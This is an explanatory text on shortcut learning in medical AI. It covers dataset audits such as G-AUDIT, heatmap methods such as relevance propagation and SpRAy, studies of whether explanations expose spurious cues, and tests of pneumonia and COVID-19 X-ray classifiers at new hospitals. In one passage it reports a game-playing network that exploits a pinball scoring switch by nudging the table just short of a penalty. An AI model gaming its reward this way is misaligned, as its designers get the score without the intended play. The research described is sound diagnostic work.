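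They also planted real artefacts, such as image compression, testing 36 combinations of artefact and strength of its link with the diagnosis. Their test correctly identified the artefact as visible in 32. The four it missed all involved light compression, which had almost no effect on models trained to recognise malignant lesions. The researchers then measured how much those models' AUC fell when they reversed the link between artefact and diagnosis. Among artefacts that were equally informative about the diagnosis, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger falls. So the two measures helped predict which artefacts would mislead a model, at least for planted artefacts in one collection of images.

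### G-AUDIT

The same group, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, extended the method to text and tables. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, call the result G-AUDIT, short for Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing. It works as follows:

1. Calculate each attribute's *utility*, which is its mutual information with the label, adjusted for chance and rescaled so that 1 means the attribute determines the label. The hospital letter would score about 0.40.
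2. Divide the dataset into parts. Train a network on all but one part to predict the attribute from the input, and apply it to the part left out. Repeat until every case has a prediction from a network that did not train on it.
3. Calculate the attribute's *detectability*, which is the mutual information between the predicted and the recorded values.
4. Plot the attributes by utility and detectability. Experts then examine those that score high on both and decide which are legitimate.
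5. If desired, estimate the possible damage. Plant an artificial mark that is fully visible, train models with the mark at various levels of utility, and test them on data where it always points to the wrong label. The fall in AUC at a real attribute's utility is roughly the worst case for that attribute.

For the reason given above, the second step uses a separate network for each label when the label affects the input, as pneumonia affects an X-ray. When the input affects the label, separating the cases by label would create false links. Suppose injuries and disease are unrelated but either can be fatal. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a disease, so the two would seem related.

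The researchers applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the label. They left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
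| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The dimensions of an image have no medical meaning, but they can indicate which camera or clinic produced it. For a utility of only 0.05, the researchers estimated a worst-case fall of about 0.2 in AUC. Networks could largely recover the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit. A hospital that crops the letters off its X-rays should therefore repeat the hospital-prediction test afterwards, because other differences between the films may still show which hospital they came from.

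The skin colour results show why utility and detectability need to be measured separately. Networks could partly predict skin colour from the images, but skin colour carried almost no information about malignancy in this collection. A model could still be more accurate for some skin colours than for others.

G-AUDIT also examined 5,201 passages from Johns Hopkins medical records, which researchers had labelled for language that might stigmatise patients. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on the specialty could still perform differently by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

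The third dataset covered 34,386 intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict who would die. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A model can easily detect missing values, and they can be informative, as Caruana and colleagues found with patients whom doctors had not tested for blood urea nitrogen.

### Rulers and cameras in skin images

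Doctors often lay a ruler beside a growth to track its size. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, published in August 2026, describes images from two clinics whose cameras differed in quality. One clinic specialised in cancer, and its images often included rulers. A model trained on images from both clinics could learn to associate cancer with rulers and that clinic's camera. Mathias Unberath, one of G-AUDIT's developers, pointed out that a smartphone photograph would have no ruler and that its camera quality would be irrelevant.

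The example illustrates the danger well, but G-AUDIT's ranking for ISIC 2019 did not include rulers or any direct measure of camera quality. Pavlak and colleagues assessed rulers in another collection, HAM10000, with additional public data about the images. After excluding age, sex and place on the body as medically relevant, they ranked the source of the images as the greatest concern, followed by skin colour, rulers and dermatologists' violet ink. The source was easier to detect and more informative about malignancy than the other three.

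### What a data audit can miss

An audit can check only what somebody has recorded, so hospitals should keep the site, machine, date and original image size with every film. A broad attribute such as the site may also reveal differences that nobody thought to list, but the audit could still miss a pencil mark that appears on films of ill patients at both hospitals.

Checking attributes one at a time can also miss combinations. Suppose half the patients at each of two equally large hospitals are ill. Hospital A uses a portable machine for ill patients and a fixed one for healthy patients, while hospital B does the reverse. Neither the hospital nor the machine alone helps predict the diagnosis, so both have a utility of zero, but together they determine it. Developers who suspect such a combination can treat "hospital and machine" as a single attribute.

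Detectability depends partly on the network that makes the predictions, and a weak network may miss a signal that the final model will find. Drenkow and colleagues got different results from different kinds of model on the intensive-care data, and they suggest using several. They also advise against a fixed threshold for concern, because scores are hard to compare between datasets.

A high score on both measures does not prove that a model uses the attribute. Hermann and colleagues found that networks of different depths relied on the shortcut feature to different degrees after training on the same kind of data. Developers therefore have to test the trained model to find out whether it uses the attribute.

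Before training, they should check that they have enough films to make such testing worthwhile. In the invented collection, the letter and the diagnosis disagree on only 300 of the 2,000 films: 200 from healthy patients at hospital A and 100 from ill patients at hospital B. A random test set of 400 films would contain about 20 from ill patients at hospital B, so missing one more diagnosis would lower the measured detection rate for that group by five percentage points. Delzer and Bender found that having too few such cases made choosing between models unreliable, so the hospitals should look for more films of this kind first.

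## Finding out what a trained model responds to

A data audit can identify the hospital letter as a likely shortcut, but it can't show whether the trained classifier uses it. A neural network may have millions of weights, and nobody can tell what it responds to by reading them. Researchers therefore use *attribution methods*, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. For images, they usually display the scores as a *heatmap*, a copy of the picture with the high-scoring parts marked in colour. If the corner with the letter is marked, the hospitals have some evidence of a shortcut. The strength of that evidence depends on how the method calculates its scores and on whether the person reading the heatmap already suspects the letter.

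### Input gradients

The simplest attribution method measures how the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. Before a classifier reports "ill" or "not ill", it calculates a number *f*(*x*) for the film *x*, and a higher number favours "ill". Write *x*ₚ for the brightness of pixel *p*. The *input gradient* consists of one value for each pixel:

*g*ₚ = ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*ₚ

If *g*ₚ is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Software can calculate all these values in one backward pass through the network, much as it does in training. (Developers can also penalise large gradients in forbidden parts of the image during training.)

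The gradient measures the output's sensitivity to small changes in the input, which can be a poor guide to what produced that output. Suppose a diagnostic network responds as strongly as it can to any legible letter in an image. Making the letter slightly brighter then changes nothing, so the gradient there is zero, even though erasing the letter might reverse the diagnosis.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

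*Layer-wise relevance propagation* instead divides the output itself among the pixels. It starts with *f*(*x*) and works backward, sharing each unit's portion among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. The pixel scores *R*ₚ must add up to the output, which is the *conservation rule*:

Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

In the basic version, unit *i* contributes *z*ᵢⱼ to unit *j* in the next layer, where *z*ᵢⱼ is the value of unit *i* times the weight of the connection. Its score is

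*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

A tiny network shows how this works. It has two inputs, the strength of the lung shadow (1 on this film) and the brightness of the letter (4). Unit A adds the two inputs together and gets 5. Unit B copies the shadow and gets 1. The output is twice A plus B, or 11. The backward pass goes as follows:

1. A contributed 10 to the output and B contributed 1, so A receives 10 and B receives 1.
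2. A's value of 5 came from the shadow (1) and the letter (4). Its 10 therefore splits into 2 for the shadow and 8 for the letter.
3. B's value came entirely from the shadow, which receives B's 1.
4. The shadow ends with 3 and the letter with 8, which add up to 11.

The gradient instead ranks the shadow above the letter, because raising the shadow by one unit would add 3 to the output, while the same increase in the letter would add only 2. So the output is more sensitive to the shadow, but the letter accounts for more of it. Erasing the letter would reduce the output from 11 to 3, a fall of 8, which is the letter's score. In a real network, where units switch on and off, the fall and the score may not match exactly.

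The conservation rule does not guarantee sensible scores. Researchers use several variants, including a "flat" rule that divides a unit's portion equally among its inputs, regardless of how much each contributed. Applied throughout the tiny network, the flat rule would give the shadow 8.25 and the letter 2.75. These scores also add up to 11, but they rank the shadow above the letter.

### The photographer's tag

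The term "Clever Hans predictor" comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They studied two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small visual patterns in the whole image and in fixed regions of it. The other was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. They recognised horses almost equally well, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6% respectively. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures with horses above pictures without.

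Relevance propagation showed that the neural network and the Fisher vector classifier used different parts of the image to recognize horses. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the tags had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

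They then edited pictures to check what the heatmaps suggested. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. They also put a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse, but it classified the picture as a horse once they pasted the tag into the corner. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they show that the answer changes with the tag.

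The Fisher vector classifier also recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. It classified a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane. In some pictures the boat itself counted against the answer "boat", because it hid part of the water.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference between the models. First, the Fisher vector classifier measured each region of the image separately, which made a mark in a fixed corner easy to exploit. Second, it had trained only on the small PASCAL collection, while the network had already learned from many more animals, including zebras and sorrel horses. A later analysis of the network's aeroplane pictures showed that it still used at least one shortcut.

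Heatmaps also helped explain how a network beat human scores at a pinball video game. They showed that it ignored the flippers. It kept the ball passing over a scoring switch indefinitely by nudging the virtual table just gently enough to avoid a penalty. On a real machine, a few strong nudges would have ended the game.

In another game, Breakout, the researchers compared relevance propagation with gradients. The player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and the network eventually learned to dig a tunnel through the wall. The relevance scores rose first on the ball, then on the paddle and finally on the tunnel. The gradient maps highlighted the area around the ball but never the tunnel. This result favours relevance propagation, though the researchers distribute software for that method and the comparison covers one game.

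### Grouping heatmaps to find unexpected strategies

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps closely, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups. It has four steps:

1. Calculate a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape.
3. Measure how similar they are to one another and group the similar ones.
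4. Use the grouping calculation to judge how many groups are clearly separate. It produces a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two successive ones indicates well-separated groups.

A person then looks at a few examples from each group and decides whether the strategy is acceptable. For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising a horse. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two relied on the tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures.

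SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. The neural network accepted only square images, so they had padded each picture by repeating the pixels at its edge. In aeroplane pictures, this usually added plain blue bands of sky, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers padded the images differently, the network's output changed considerably. An audit of the original photographs would not have found this shortcut, because it came from the researchers' own preparation of the images.

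Grouping heatmaps works best when a model uses different strategies on different images. If the pneumonia classifier relied on the letter in every film from hospital A, those heatmaps might form one large group that looked typical. Someone would still have to look at the heatmaps and notice that the bright spot was outside the lungs.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now build on a *foundation model*, a large network that somebody else has trained on a huge collection of data. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and developers train a smaller classifier on those numbers. Much of the original training is unsupervised, meaning it needs no labels such as "ill" or "horse". CLIP, a widely used foundation model, learned by matching images from the internet with their accompanying text.

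*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported shortcut learning in anomaly detectors, one kind of unsupervised model. Every detector in that study relied on shortcuts at least sometimes. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, report that shortcuts are widespread in unsupervised models. Their preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), claims to show this for the first time, despite the earlier findings on anomaly detectors.

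One experiment in the preprint resembles the two-hospital example. The researchers combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 from a collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. Every positive X-ray therefore came from GitHub. They trained a classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. It scored 88.6% on the test set, with both diagnoses counting equally. It made no mistakes on the NIH X-rays but wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub X-rays without COVID-19. That figure is a rough estimate because the test set had only 25 of them.

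To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used an extension of relevance propagation called BiLRP. It takes two images that a model represents as similar and divides the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 films, much of the similarity came from written annotations on both films. The researchers conclude that the classifier's false alarms came from PubMedCLIP's reliance on text. That is plausible, but the mixture of sources may also have contributed. Only 168 of the 2,720 negative training films came from GitHub, so any visible sign of that source, text or not, would have helped the classifier.

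Tests on photographs isolate the shortcuts better. The researchers trained simple classifiers on several representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck or sixteen kinds of fish. They then changed the pictures so that a suspected shortcut no longer helped:

| Base model | Task | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Trucks | A logo on every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% |
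| Trained with labels | Trucks | A logo on every picture | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| SimCLR | Fish | Only pictures with people, categories rebalanced | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Fish | Only pictures with people, categories rebalanced | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | Fish | Only pictures with people, categories rebalanced | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP had relied on a logo that appeared on garbage trucks. When the researchers removed the internal features of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy with the logos returned to 85.0%, which is good evidence that those features had caused the drop in accuracy. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn by giving similar representations to different crops of the same photograph. A person in the centre tends to appear in both crops, so features of people are enough to match the crops, and the models responded to the people rather than the fish.

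The researchers also tested models that inspect factory products for defects. One model flagged a product if its image differed enough from images of sound products, but it relied partly on fine pixel noise. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smoothed out the noise, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

A classifier built on a fixed representation can use only the information in that representation. If the base model has emphasised text and suppressed the features of fish, every later classifier starts with plenty of information about text and little about fish. Developers can try to compensate, but they have to do so again for every new task. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, says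 that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. It calls such base models "a single point of failure". This reliance might do no harm on films without writing, but the two hospitals' films have letters on them, so this base model would make their problem worse.

### Huskies and wolves

An earlier experiment, in *Why Should I Trust You?*, helped make researchers optimistic about explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

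"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) describes an experiment with a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers showed people ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but it had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. More than a third of the participants trusted the classifier at this point. Slightly under half mentioned snow as something it might be using, though all of them suggested other patterns too. The researchers then showed them which parts of the images had most influenced the predictions. Trust fell substantially, and more people identified the snow.

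The researchers acknowledged that their sample was small. The task was also easy in ways that a similar task in a hospital may not be, because snow is visible and has a familiar name, and the ten examples included both kinds of mistake that would arouse suspicion. Many participants had thought of snow before they saw any explanation.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, whether explanations would alert users to a spurious cue they don't already know about. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for knee X-rays without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag.

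Researchers planted shortcuts in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, each appearing with only one category. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put the tag on images of children before puberty. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, they added it to images that the model had placed in other categories and measured how often the model switched its answer to the shortcut's category. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

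The researchers then examined three kinds of explanation:

- heatmaps from input gradients and three related methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image
- concept scores, which measure how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag"
- lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction

The study scored the similarity of two heatmaps from 0 to 1, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. When the hand X-rays carried the tag and the model relied on it, the heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map of the tag. So the heatmaps could confirm a visible shortcut that somebody already suspected. But heatmaps for normal models that ignored the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, which a user could easily mistake for reliance on it. None of the heatmap methods reliably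 revealed the blur. Concept scores gave fewer false alarms, but they also missed the blur, and they require the user to name the concept first.

For the engineer who doesn't know about the tag, the relevant comparison uses films without it. On these hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods gave different maps for the two kinds of model, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But the engineer has only one model, so she can't compare its heatmaps with a normal model's. Even if she could, a difference on films without the tag would not show that the tag was the cause.

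The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
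|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the shortcut model a 3, compared with 4 from those who saw none. The explanations seem to have made people a little warier, but 3 is still the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are unreliable for finding shortcuts the user does not already suspect.

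### The reply and later evidence

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than this suggests. Using pictures of simple shapes, they trained 100 models with a shortcut and 100 without for each of three planted marks. They then trained a second classifier to predict from an explanation whether it came from a model with the shortcut. On explanations from models not used in its training, it was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps and 80% to 89% with influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on some pictures without the planted mark.

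They also criticised the similarity scores. In a toy test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, barely below the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. This is a serious weakness in the measure, but it does not affect the ratings from the 200 participants. The second classifier also had an advantage that the engineer lacks, because it learned from 140 other models whose use of the same shortcut was already known. Cardozo and colleagues themselves conclude that people often cannot perceive the information in the explanations, so they largely accept the practical objection, but their work gives researchers a reason to look for better tools.

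The objection also applies only partly to SpRAy, since Adebayo and colleagues tested neither SpRAy nor relevance propagation. SpRAy did find a shortcut that nobody was looking for, the blue bands in the aeroplane pictures, but one discovery cannot show how many others it misses. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) report identifying and reducing shortcuts in four medical datasets, using three types of neural network. The team includes Lapuschkin and Samek, two of SpRAy's inventors, so this is not independent confirmation.

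Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under harder conditions, with little data and a shortcut that almost always agreed with the label. They used it to sort images into groups for later repair, and found that it struggled when the features were complex or one group was very small. The pneumonia data contain a very small group, since only 100 of the 2,000 films show ill patients with the letter B. Delzer and Bender nevertheless knew of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling the groups by hand.

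Most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it, according to Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues (2024). They screened 173 papers for a review of the Clever Hans effect in the field and analysed 37 in detail.

Unlike the imagined engineer, the two hospitals already suspect the letter because of their audit. They should follow the advice of Adebayo and colleagues and calculate heatmaps for the answer "ill" on films that carry the letter A, which goes with that answer. If the heatmaps highlight the corner with the letter, that could still be a false alarm, so they need to change the letter and see whether the diagnosis changes. They should also group the heatmaps from both hospitals to look for shortcuts that nobody has listed. If the heatmaps highlight the lungs instead, the doctors still can't assume that the model is using the shadow. A heatmap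 shows only where the model's evidence is, and the same pixels may carry scanner noise or traces of the patient's race.

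## Testing the model on other hospitals, patient subgroups and altered inputs

Pfungst discovered what Hans was responding to by changing the conditions and counting the right answers. Developers can test a trained classifier the same way, by running it at a hospital that supplied no training images, comparing only patients whose images share the suspect feature, or editing the images.

### How the hospital letter affects the scores

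The AUC of the rule "marker A means ill" can be worked out by hand. The pooled collection has 900 films from ill patients and 1,100 from healthy ones, which makes 990,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The rule gives a higher score to whichever film has the letter A:

- in 720,000 pairs, the ill patient has an A and the healthy one a B, so the rule ranks them correctly
- in 250,000 pairs, both have the same letter, so the rule ties and earns half a point
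- in 20,000 pairs, the ill patient has a B and the healthy one an A, so the rule ranks them wrongly

AUC = (720,000 + 125,000) / 990,000 ≈ 0.85

The rule scores any two patients from the same hospital equally, so its whole advantage comes from pairs with one patient from hospital A and one from hospital B.

Suppose a third hospital, C, also marks its films with an A, and 10% of its patients have pneumonia. The marker rule predicts pneumonia for every patient there and is correct for 10% of them.

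A real network would probably use both the letter and the shadow. From the pooled films, it would learn that the chance of pneumonia is 94% with an A and a shadow, 50% with an A and no shadow, 31% with a B and a shadow, and 3% with a B and no shadow. Suppose it reports pneumonia whenever the chance is above 40%. The three models then compare as follows:

| Model uses | AUC, pooled films | AUC within hospital A or B | AUC at hospital C | Accuracy at hospital C |
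|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Shadow only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 10% |

The model that uses both has the best pooled score. At hospital C, it still ranks patients as well as the shadow rule does, because a letter that appears on every film cannot change their order. But it gives patients without a shadow a 50% chance of pneumonia when the true figure is about 3%, so it reports pneumonia in everyone. Developers who looked only at the AUC would miss this, so a test at a new hospital should also check the predicted probabilities and the final answers.

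### Pneumonia in three American hospital systems

The classifier that had learned to detect a metal token came from a study with much the same design, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, then tested it on other patients from both places and on the Indiana X-rays.

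On the pooled test films, the network had an AUC of 0.931. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on one hospital system at a time, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at the NIH and 0.815 at Indiana.

The network ranked patients at Indiana about as well as it ranked them within Mount Sinai, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 may not reflect a loss of skill at the new site. The pooled score of 0.931 was high mainly because the two training hospitals had such different pneumonia rates. The Indiana score is also imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the 3,807 films there showed pneumonia.

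Zech and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each test set so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases. It then wrongly flagged 29% of the films without pneumonia in the pooled test set, 55% at Mount Sinai alone, and 77% at both the NIH and Indiana.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built five artificial groups of patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall rate was always 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the two. They trained a new network on each group:

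| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC, pooled test films | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the rates moved apart in either direction, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score fell. This is strong evidence that unequal rates inflate a pooled score, but weaker evidence that they make a network perform worse at a new hospital, because the confidence intervals for the Indiana scores overlap.

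Separate networks identified the hospital from the film with 99.95% accuracy for NIH films and 99.98% for Mount Sinai films. The metal token was especially influential, but covering it would not have hidden which hospital a film came from. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

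Training and using a model at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common in the ward X-rays, at 41.1% against 32.8%. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that one stored its images with black and white reversed. Even machines of the same model can differ. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of four scanners that combine light with ultrasound. Networks identified which scanner had produced an image with 100% accuracy, and disease classifiers used the differences between scanners when the scanner correlated with the diagnosis.

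### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In Zech and colleagues' data, every hospital had patients with and without pneumonia. But early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so anything that revealed the source also revealed the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data combined this way to see what they learned. Their positive X-rays came from a GitHub collection of 408 images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative ones came from the NIH. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team eventually audited hundreds of models, because chance variation in training can produce models that differ considerably.

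The networks did well on new films from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish films and tested them on the first collection. They had expected fewer shortcuts, because the positive and negative Spanish films came from the same region and the same research team had published them. These networks also did well on films like those they were trained on, but poorly on the first collection. The negative Spanish films had come from one hospital and the positive ones from several, over different periods.

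DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the fall. Simpler models did not generalise any better, so the network's size did not explain it. "Positive" might also have meant different things in the two collections. Images in scientific publications probably tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels relied on laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the fall persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These results make shortcuts the most likely explanation, but they do not show which shortcuts the network used.

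Later work suggests that careful collection can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with networks that were each designed to detect one shortcut. In COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, positive and negative X-rays differed in sharpness and contrast. The other three, assembled by medical professionals, showed neither difference, though they may still contain other shortcuts. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, adding more X-rays does not necessarily help. A review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models of this kind, and the paper names shortcut learning as a major reason.

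### Other reasons for a fall at a new hospital

A model that uses only legitimate features can also do worse at another hospital. Suppose hospital C X-rays its patients earlier in their illness, when only half of those with pneumonia have a visible shadow. The AUC of the shadow rule, which doesn't use letters, then falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

In Zech and colleagues' study, Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at the NIH, and many were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted a film as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility, while the other collections used stricter labels. A model can therefore lose accuracy at a new hospital partly because that hospital uses different criteria for labelling films.

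Performance can fall even within one hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays from one institution and got an AUC of 0.76. The AUC was 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which extended almost a year later. For models that analyze microscope slides, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists further sources of variation: staining, scanners, the thickness of the tissue section, the mix of patients, and differences between the laboratory tests that supply the labels.

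A model can also do well at a new hospital while relying on a shortcut. If 80% of hospital C's patients had pneumonia, the marker rule would be correct for 80% of them. Some shortcuts work almost everywhere because hospitals follow the same medical practice. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that recognises the tube could pass tests at many hospitals but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who still need the diagnosis.

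DeGrave and colleagues found a similar problem in models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at new hospitals as well as the original ones. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it to pass the external test. The researchers concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. Their tests support this but did not measure the share directly.

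### Comparing patients who share the suspect feature

Developers who suspect that a model relies on a particular feature can hold that feature constant. If they compare only films with the letter A, the letter cannot help the model. They can also divide the films by both letter and diagnosis. The marker rule is wrong about every healthy patient at hospital A and every ill patient at hospital B, so its accuracy in the worst group is zero, while the shadow rule scores 80% in every group. Some training methods try to raise this worst-group accuracy directly.

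Dawood, Minhas and colleagues published a large study of this kind in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Doctors choose some cancer treatments according to *biomarkers*, such as mutations in a tumour's genes. Laboratories normally identify these by molecular testing, but developers have trained networks to predict them from microscope images of the tissue, which would be cheaper and faster. The researchers tested several leading methods on samples from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

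One of the biomarkers was a mutation in the gene BRAF. In colorectal cancer, it often occurs together with *microsatellite instability*, or MSI, in which errors build up in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. A network can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well in a mixed group of patients by recognising MSI, but this doesn't help it tell which tumours with MSI also have the mutation. When the researchers tested models within subgroups, for instance only MSI-positive tumours or only high-grade breast cancers, accuracy fell substantially. The mistake matters to patients because the two biomarkers point to different treatments. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the paper's warning that a model which confuses them may have a high overall AUC and still lack clinical utility.

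The researchers also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, the tumour's *grade*. This is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks, and it is usually already in the patient's record. The University of Warwick reports accuracy of just over 80% for the networks on certain tasks and about 75% for grade alone, so grade achieved most of the networks' accuracy by itself. Zech and colleagues made the same kind of comparison using a rule based only on each hospital's pneumonia rate. Developers can usually set up such a comparison in an afternoon.

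The comparison does not prove that the networks used grade, because two predictors can reach similar scores from different evidence. A fall in score within subgroups is better evidence, but it depends on what the researchers hold constant. If a mutation itself makes a tumour look more abnormal, then grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade discards real evidence of it. For example, among pneumonia films that all have a shadow, the shadow rule's AUC is 0.50, the same as the marker rule's among films that all have an A. The test shows how much a model depends on a feature, but judging whether that dependence is a fault requires the hospital's record of permitted features.

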